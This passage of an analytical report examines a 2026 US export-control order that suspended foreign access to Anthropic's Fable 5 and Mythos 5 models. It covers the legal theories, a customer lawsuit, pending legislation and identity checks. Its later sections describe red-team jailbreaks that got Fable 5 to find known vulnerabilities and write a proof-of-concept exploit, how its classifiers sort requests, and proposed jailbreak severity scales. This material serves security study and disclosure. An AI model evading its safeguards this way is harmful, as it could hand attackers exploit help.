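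Section 744.22 is also narrower than the order. It concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order also covered people such as a Canadian programmer fixing a billing system. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a public factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

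Anthropic might also have invoked § 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible defense, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public. The argument is hard to reconcile with the first objection, because Anthropic would be claiming both that customers never receive the model and that it has published the model to everyone. It works better as a fallback. If Commerce insisted that giving someone access to Fable 5 means releasing it, Anthropic could respond that it had already released the model to anyone who wanted an account. This would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use.

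Reddie notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Oddly, this exemption leaves a developer that gives away its weights in a safer legal position than one that keeps them on its own servers behind safeguards.

Other laws might not have served Commerce better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US economic sanctions, covers many kinds of dealings besides exports, and sanctions on Russia under it already restrict some cloud services. But to protect the free exchange of ideas, IEEPA bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury office that runs sanctions also lacks a direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

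Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly route within the EAR. BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for items not yet on the control list. It could publish a control there that defines the models of concern by their technical features, so that every developer would know which models were covered. BIS would first have to identify those features, which was hardly possible in a day.

### The best case for Commerce

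Loveless, an export attorney who finds the government's case persuasive, gives the simplest defense of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability the law exists to govern. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, Loveless says, the cautious course was to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later.

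The need for speed explains why Lutnick wrote a letter instead of proposing a rule. A rule that took effect months later would have been useless against a flaw that attackers could exploit that night. But urgency does not make remote use an export. Treating it as one requires a legal theory, and the most promising theory starts from the model's answers.

The dispute about release does not arise for an answer, since Anthropic plainly delivers it to the user. If some answers are controlled technology and Fable 5's safeguards cannot reliably block them, Anthropic cannot know in advance which foreign users will get one. Commerce could argue that the only safe course was to stop all foreign use until the safeguards improved. Rozenshtein thought the government would need a preventive argument like this, and that it would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. He called the legal authority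 for the order plausible, and contrasted it with the Pentagon's "legally dubious" designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

But Lutnick did not use this theory. He imposed the requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use. Courts generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, so government lawyers might not have been able to substitute a better theory later. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers that do not exist yet look like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

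Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If enough access makes such copying possible, the difference between using a model and possessing it becomes less clear.

This argument is stronger than the comparison with object code suggests. Reverse-engineering object code recovers one program, while distilling a strong model may give a laboratory much of a very general ability. But distillation requires automated querying on a large scale. That risk might justify requiring a license for customers who send millions of requests, or requiring Anthropic to detect them, but it is a poor reason to stop a programmer in Toronto from using the model to fix one bug.

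As for the worldwide scope, § 744.22 covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account from Beijing under his own name, particularly since Anthropic bars use from China, but he could use a stolen account or a front company in a friendly country. A control that covered only the listed countries would be easy to get around. Commerce seems to have reasoned this way, since it wrote in its June 26 letter that it had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But almost anything sold online carries a risk of diversion, and if that risk always justified a worldwide requirement, the list of countries in § 744.22 would mean little.

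The order was probably lawful insofar as it kept the weights from foreign persons, and Commerce might have been able to defend a control on attack tools that the models produced. The ban on all foreign use went beyond the established reading of the rules. But Commerce might still have won in court, because judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the Pentagon's designation.

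### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. It sued the government and named Lutnick among the defendants. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

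MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes the complaint, in which Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It asked the court to set the order aside and to block it in the meantime with a preliminary injunction.

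Legion argued that neither ECRA nor the EAR supports treating cloud access to a model as a release. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which IEEPA protects, but this argument was of limited use because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA. The procedural claim also faced an obstacle, because § 4821 of the same title exempts most actions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion's most important claim was therefore that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

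The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* quotes a filing in which Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion said AI was advancing too fast for it to regain the ground it lost while the model was off. The government could have replied that Legion still had Anthropic's other models, and that Anthropic itself had chosen to switch off Fable 5 for Americans as well. That reply would have been weaker for the Canadian programmers, because the order covered them directly if remote use counted as an export.

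Anthropic took no part in the case. It told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. The company's own lawsuits concerned the Pentagon's designation, not the June order. One of them was brought under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and Parloff (2026) covered its July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the controls and access returned. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, announced this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), dated July 31. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". With the order gone, Legion had little left to ask a judge for, and Commerce never had to defend its reading of the law in court.

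### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on remote access when Lutnick wrote his letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its sponsors introduced it in April 2025, long before Fable 5 existed. Lawmakers have been especially concerned about Chinese companies that rent time on advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy.

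ECRA now covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access throughout the law, defined as a foreign person's use of a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, to access an item under US jurisdiction that is in a different place from them. For the access to count, the Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also add remote access to § 4813(a)(15), one of the provisions the four House members cited when they asked Lutnick what authority he was relying on.

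Such a law would make the Toronto programmer's use of the model much easier to regulate. Commerce would no longer have to show that Anthropic had released the model to her or sent it across the border. It would be enough that she used a controlled item remotely and that the Secretary had found a serious risk. Commerce would still have to show that the model on the server was an item under its jurisdiction, but that is fairly easy for weights. The bill would also require the Secretary to inform congressional committees of planned regulations on remote access, including the risk involved and the likely economic effect, but would not require the committees' approval.

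Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today, since the House would have had little need to grant a power the department already had. The bill is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the rules in January, but weaker evidence of what ECRA means, because it has passed only the House and is not law, and because legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency arguably already has.

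The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A Senate version that David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in December 2025 went to the same committee, as WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* records. In November, Commerce issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing power, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The regulation addresses the rental of computing power, which worried Congress before the question arose of whether a chatbot's answer was an export.

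## Why did Anthropic remove access for every customer?

Lutnick's letter restricted access for foreigners, but by about 10 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic had cut off its American customers too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the shutdown as the "net effect" of the order and as necessary to ensure compliance. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the order's scope left it no choice.

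Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign, and the order took effect immediately, so it had no time to build a way to check. An online account typically comes with an email address and a payment card, but neither reveals citizenship. A foreign student in Boston, for example, can have an American bank card. Many people also used the models through other companies' products and had no account with Anthropic.

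### Following one request

Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary visa works in Austin, Texas, for the American subsidiary of a German carmaker. She asks her coding assistant why a test is failing. A software vendor makes the assistant and buys access to Fable 5 through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock. If using the model counts as receiving it, her request is a deemed export to India, and Anthropic needs a license before the model answers.

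| Who handles the request | What they usually know about her | What they would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Her citizenship and visa status, from personnel records | Connect those records to her software accounts |
| The coding tool's vendor | Her work email address and her employer's name | Get every customer to declare each user's status, and attach it to each request |
| The cloud provider | The vendor's account and billing details | Demand the declaration from the vendor and pass it on |
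| Anthropic | Which platform the request came through, and its text | Refuse any request without a declaration |

Her employer knows her nationality, but the government sent its letter to Anthropic, and a vendor and a cloud provider stood between the two companies. The vendor and the cloud provider had little reason to ask about citizenship before June 12, and Anthropic could not make them start that evening.

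Some requests have no obvious user. An AI agent that tests software overnight may send hundreds of requests for a team with members in several countries, and it is unclear whose nationality would count. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might need controls on indirect use through embedded tools, autonomous agents and any system that sends prompts or code to a restricted model.

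### Why blocking by country would not have worked

Websites often restrict access by location, which they infer from a visitor's internet address. That would not have satisfied the order, which covered the engineer in Austin even though she is in the United States.

Anthropic might still have needed to block access from other countries. The letter required a license for transfers to any destination worldwide, so under Commerce's interpretation Anthropic also had to stop Americans from using the models abroad. To comply without a license, it had to know who each user was and where they were.

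Location is also hard to establish. People can disguise their internet address with a virtual private network. In the engineer's case, the request would probably reach Anthropic from the vendor's or the cloud provider's server, and it would look much the same if she were in Stuttgart.

### Could Anthropic have kept Americans online?

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, antirez asked why Anthropic could not ask users for their passports and admit only those who qualified. Another user replied that this would take a lot of time and money to set up, and that Anthropic would do better to try to get the controls lifted.

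Anthropic had been asking some users for a government-issued ID and a live selfie since April, but confirming who someone was did not necessarily show whether the order covered them. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries, according to its help page. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that most American states' driver's licenses do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them.

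Requiring an American passport would have excluded too many people, because the export rules do not treat green-card holders as foreign. Anthropic would have had to accept green cards as well. Some people writing about the order got this wrong, including Tech Jacks Solutions, which told readers that export law counts green-card holders as foreign nationals.

Checking documents might have worked for individual subscribers. For business customers, each company would have had to certify by contract that only US persons inside the United States would use the model, and that its suppliers would enforce the same rule. Defense contractors already screen staff this way for work on controlled technology. But a company incorporated abroad is itself a foreign person, so the German carmaker could not have qualified even if all its staff held US passports, although its American subsidiary might have.

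Anthropic could not have arranged any of this on a Friday evening. Export law generally allows civil penalties even for accidental violations. The company said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so a check that wrongly admitted one foreign user in a thousand would have produced many violations. A global shutoff was therefore the only safe option for Fable 5 that first night. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* called it "the path of least resistance" for a service on which many customers share the same system.

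It is harder to explain why Fable 5 stayed off for Americans until July 1. Anthropic could have shut everything down and then readmitted customers as it verified them, starting with American companies that already screened their staff. Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22, and Tech Jacks Solutions corrected reports that Fable 5 had returned with mandatory identity checks and geographic blocks.

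Anthropic probably thought the work was not worth doing. It called the order a misunderstanding, and its technical staff were meeting Commerce officials by June 15. It could therefore hope for a settlement before any new system was ready. Offering Fable 5 only to Americans would also have implied that nationality was a sensible test of who could safely use the model.

Selective access would have been easier for Mythos 5, since only approved organizations could use it and Anthropic knew who they were. An American organization did not need a license if it could limit the model to US persons in the United States. Anthropic might therefore have kept a few of these organizations connected, though many large technology companies and banks have foreign staff on their security teams. On June 26, the government decided to let some US organizations back in, which suggests that selective access was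 workable, at least with official approval.

*Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter from Weiss Ratings, says the detail that should worry investors is Anthropic's decision to go further than the order. This criticism is unfair for the first night, but it has some merit for the two and a half weeks that followed.

### Identity checks since the order

Anthropic was already preparing to expand its identity checks before the order, although many users assumed that the order was the reason for that summer's expansion. In December 2025, it announced that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18. In April 2026, it said it was working with an outside firm, Persona Identities, to check ID documents. On June 8, four days before the order, it updated its privacy policy to cover the checks, effective July 8.

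The policy applies to the individual consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic may ask for ID when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of routine "platform integrity checks". Anthropic did not specify which capabilities.

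Persona's involvement made the suspicion worse. Researchers had found earlier in the year that the firm was comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists, and the chat service Discord dropped a plan to work with it. Anthropic said that its contract limits how Persona can use the data. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar told one angry customer on X that the update applied to "a small subset of users" and was unrelated to Fable or Mythos.

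Anthropic now has a working system for matching a face to a passport, which it could adapt if the government issued a similar order again. It would still have to record citizenship and residency, and find a way to cover people who use its models through other companies.

### What customers and staff lost

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, the company's statement means that Mythos Preview, the older model that Project Glasswing partners were already using, also stayed available. Most customers could therefore use a weaker model at half the price per token, and they had had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5.

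Companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products or internal systems suffered most. A program that calls a specific model by name can fail when that model becomes unavailable, unless a developer has specified a substitute. Companies such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, also could not plan around the outage because Anthropic did not control when it would end.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for the models in places they might not expect. Some software switches automatically to a supplier's newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without ever choosing it. The firm suggested that clients:

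- find every tool that could call either model, including through an alias or a fallback setting
- work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use the models, directly or through an automated workflow
- ask whether any supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model
- keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it.

It also warned that switching to Opus 4.8 did not remove the need for a compliance review. For instance, a bank that has promised a client to validate any new model may have to validate Opus 4.8 before sending it the client's data. Greenberg Traurig recommended such checks for any advanced model, in case the government later restricted others.

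The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, wherever they worked. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" and noted that it could stop staff in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models. Anthropic could identify the affected employees much more easily than the affected customers, because employers keep records of their workers' immigration status. It announced the shutdown for customers but did not say whether its American staff kept using the models internally.

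Losing access mattered more at Anthropic than it would at most companies. Anthropic told investors in October that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A foreign engineer there had to use an older model for that work, and one whose job was to study or repair Fable 5 itself had no substitute.

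### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic does not appear to have published how much revenue it lost, but its results give a rough sense of scale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses a slightly lower early figure, $16.8 billion, and puts growth since the second quarter at 45%. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or roughly $127 million a day from all its products. The shutdown covered the last 18 days of the second quarter, when the company would have taken in about $2.3 billion at that rate.

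Only part of this was at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of the revenue in those weeks, and that customers sent the same work to Opus 4.8 at half the price. Anthropic would then have lost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. It would have lost more if some of those customers had left for a competitor instead.

Despite the shutdown, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Rijo. Rijo also reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and attributes it to spending on short-term computing power.

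Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz's explanations include disappointment with several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and possibly a seasonal dip, but not the suspension. Mowshowitz also mentions the data retention rules for Fable 5, which Anthropic admitted on June 12 carried "real costs" with customers.

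In its prospectus, Anthropic recounts the June restrictions and warns investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic says such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome. It also warns of possible "material revenue losses", but in a passage about the dispute with the Pentagon.

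In June, the larger worry was the stock market listing, which Anthropic was planning for as early as the fall at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before May 21, 2027, from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that disclosure would matter more than sales, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators might spend extra time on that section. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". The government lifted the controls long before the filing was due, and Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26.

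## How serious was the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered this a small lapse in an unusually cautious filter, but the administration saw it as a way around the only thing preventing the public from using Mythos 5's abilities.

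The published evidence supports Anthropic's claim that weaker models could also produce what the researchers obtained from Fable 5. It does not show how much more someone could have obtained from Fable 5 with the same method.

### What the model produced

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, has given the fullest independent account of Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed her. She writes on her blog that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws (extracts in Willison, 2026). Every flaw they meant the model to find was therefore already known.

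On June 12, Anthropic described the results as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention any code for exploiting one, which it confirmed only on June 30. By then, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) had reported that Amazon's concerns centered on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", short programs that trigger a flaw to show that it is real. Security teams write them to understand flaws and check that repairs work, but they can also save an attacker time. Anthropic's first statement therefore made the finding sound somewhat less serious than it was.

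Kahn (2026) notes that an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses in code. The attacker would still have to turn a weakness into a working attack, which is often the harder part.

### How the classifiers sort requests

Anthropic does not want Fable 5 to refuse every request related to security, because programmers deal with security all the time. Its classifiers distinguish three broad groups of requests.

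| Request | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging a program | Allow it, unless it falls within the safety margin |
| Ambiguous | Searching for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders and attackers alike | Block it |
| Harmful | Building a chain of exploits | Block it |

The "safety margin" is the benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Suppose a student asks why a login page in a homework exercise is insecure. The request is almost certainly innocent, but it looks a little like one from someone studying a real target. If the classifiers let through every request that was probably innocent, they would also let through some well-disguised requests from attackers. Anthropic therefore requires a request to look clearly safe, and accepts that the student will sometimes get an answer from a weaker model instead.

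It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers noticed on launch day and complained online that they could not get the model to do basic defensive work.

Because of the margin, a user can get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak when the user gets an answer from inside the margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behavior, so Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behavior. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

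After the model returned, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what it blocks, and the list mostly supports its view of Amazon's finding. The "low-risk dual use" category includes identifying vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and much of that category falls inside the safety margin. Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss counts as "high-risk".

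The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic wrote that Amazon's technique involved only routine defensive work, but it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that triggers one simple flaw falls far short of an attack on a defended network, but by Anthropic's own categories, this result looks more serious than the others.

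### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It named three that could identify the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It listed eight: those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

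So an attacker did not need Fable 5 to get these particular results. Anthropic ran the test itself and had much to gain from the outcome, but it named the models and reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, either of which could have checked the result. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

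A more basic limit of the comparison is that the tasks were too easy. If all eight models can produce the demonstration, the test cannot show how much better Fable 5 is than the others. Someone who used the same bypass on harder code might have found flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but they might also have run into one of Fable 5's other defenses, which include training the model to decline dangerous requests and analyzing patterns of misuse afterwards.

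In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz illustrates this objection with a bear that escapes its cage and eats two flowers. The escape matters even though the bear has done no harm. Mowshowitz accepts that reasoning in many AI safety cases but not in this one, because Fable 5 had only done defensive work that it should do.

Mowshowitz also proposes an experiment to settle the question. The target would be valuable, real software, still unpatched, in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did clearly better, that would show that the bypass gave access to something dangerous.

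Neither side appears to have published such a test. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether it had tried the technique on harder targets.

### The case that it was serious

In his June 13 post, White House adviser David Sacks argued that the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails separating a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the problem was not serious, because he could not see how such a bypass could be anything but serious.

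Anthropic had given officials reason to talk this way. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and warned at the June launch that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official who believed these warnings would naturally treat any failure of the safeguards as an emergency, even though the first people to get past them had found only simple flaws.

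The timing of Amazon's warning made matters worse. It reached the White House on June 11, the same day news came out that Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours. The claim came from Senator Mark Warner, who told The Economist he had heard it from the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd. *The Once And Future Fable #4*, a later post in the same series, points out that this happened in a red-team exercise (an authorized test attack) and that a series of misunderstandings had inflated the claim. The post says some people in the government got carried away by it, but still calls the underlying result a big deal.

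Officials could also point out that Amazon's researchers got around part of Fable 5's safeguards within about two days of its release, even though testers had spent thousands of hours on them before launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. A hostile intelligence service with more time might do better than these friendly testers.

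But other models' safeguards had done worse. CNAS also reports that in April the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The administration did not restrict that model, which it considered less capable than Mythos.

Sacks's description went well beyond the published evidence. Nobody has publicly shown Fable 5 operating as anything like a weapon. Mythos was alarming because it could find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help. Kahn notes that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the British institute tests hacking ability, and that Amazon's technique did not unlock this skill. According to Moussouris, the researchers also had to do part of the work by hand.

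The government's best argument was therefore that officials could not yet know how well the technique would work on harder code. On June 12, hardly anyone outside Amazon had had more than a day to study the finding. This uncertainty was a decent reason to take Fable 5 offline for a few days while experts ran the kind of test Mowshowitz describes, but a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz also argues, because the approved organizations that used Mythos 5 already had access to its cyber abilities without a jailbreak.

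### What Amazon, CAISI and outside experts said

Amazon has not said publicly how serious it thought the flaw was. The closest it has come is AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote just before Fable 5's return. She wrote that the guardrails' most important objective was to deny adversaries the ability to do "deep vulnerability research". Finding simple flaws that much weaker models can also find hardly seems to qualify, but Herzog did not discuss the June finding. She said that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections, and that the latest version would not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities".

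CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic, which wrote on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is an interested party, but it was unlikely to misquote a Commerce Department body on the day the department lifted the controls.

The statement is awkward for the government because the head of BIS told lawmakers in July that doing the analysis was CAISI's job. If CAISI already thought on June 12 that the original safeguards were so strong, it is hard to see what technical analysis supported the order. But CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap.

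Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work without bypassing a guardrail. She called such work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She also told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that this was "the model working as intended".

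That last phrase goes too far, because Anthropic accepts that its safeguards were set to block this behavior. She argues more persuasively that they should not have been, because removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. In her view, a stricter filter therefore mainly hurts defenders.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report, but she says the company is not paying her, and she has advised the US government on cybersecurity. Axios reported that the administration was portraying her as a "radical Democrat", which does not rebut her technical account. A few days after the order, Mowshowitz wrote that nobody seemed to have disputed her description of the report.

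By June 16, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter, organized by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the order. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They disagreed with Anthropic as well as the government, since Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this bypass.

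The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that Fable 5 differs from other models less in raw ability than in how little help it needs. Experts can get strong results from a cheaper model by building a good harness, the software around a model that directs its work. A company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results this way. Fable 5 can work with a simpler harness and less detailed instructions. If Schneier is right, a broad jailbreak would add fairly little to what a skilled attacker can already do, but it could make an unskilled one much more dangerous.

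### Scoring the finding

In June, companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, which was part of the problem. On June 30 Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

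The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria and combines them into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The table illustrates how the criteria could apply to Amazon's finding, based on the arguments each side made in June. It is not a rating published by either side.

| Criterion | What it measures | As Anthropic might score it | As the government might score it |
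|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models did the same | High, because a Mythos-class model lies behind the safeguards |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Low, because it produced only a few simple findings | High, because nobody had shown that it would fail on other code |
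| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Low, because people had to do several steps by hand | High, because the technique itself was simple |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Low, because Amazon reported it privately | High, because Amazon found it within days |

Under the draft rules, the first row, capability gain, matters most because a jailbreak with zero gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

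Anthropic's comparison of models is the evidence this rule requires, so the company's own scale favors its position. The government would object that the score should reflect what the technique could produce, not only what Amazon tried. The draft partly allows for this, because assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula understates the real risk. They may also raise it if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may never lower it. Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix this flaw would therefore have counted against Anthropic, although the company later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

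Her defense of Fable 5 also makes a low breadth score harder to justify. If the model was only doing what defenders need every day, it would presumably do the same for most code it was given. Anthropic could not have claimed a zero anyway, because under the draft a zero is only for a technique that works on a single vulnerability, and Amazon had found several.

The discoverability score would have risen within days. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is public. Amazon's technique was private on June 12, but by June 15 Moussouris had described it on her blog and the press had repeated her description.

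On the published evidence, a neutral assessor would probably score the finding's capability gain at or near zero. The difference between zero and a low score could matter a good deal, because a finding scored at zero is merely informational, while even a low score would make the other three criteria count. The technique was simple and soon became public.

Four days before Anthropic proposed its scale, CNAS proposed a different one, written by Ben Hayum. Hayum would judge how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. He would also judge its depth, meaning whether it works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, though depth matters for a model whose most worrying skill is running a long attack by itself. Hayum also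 wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, so that the government would not have to rely on the developer's own comparison.

### The framework since June

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the detailed scoring rules and asked for criticism from researchers, companies and governments. In late November, Anthropic still called the framework an early draft on its page.

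The company also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the program much more transparent than usual. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But Anthropic does not pay for submissions, and the program excludes jailbreaks related to chemical or biological weapons. According to AI Frontiers, most other AI laboratories exclude all jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

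## How did competitors and business customers react?

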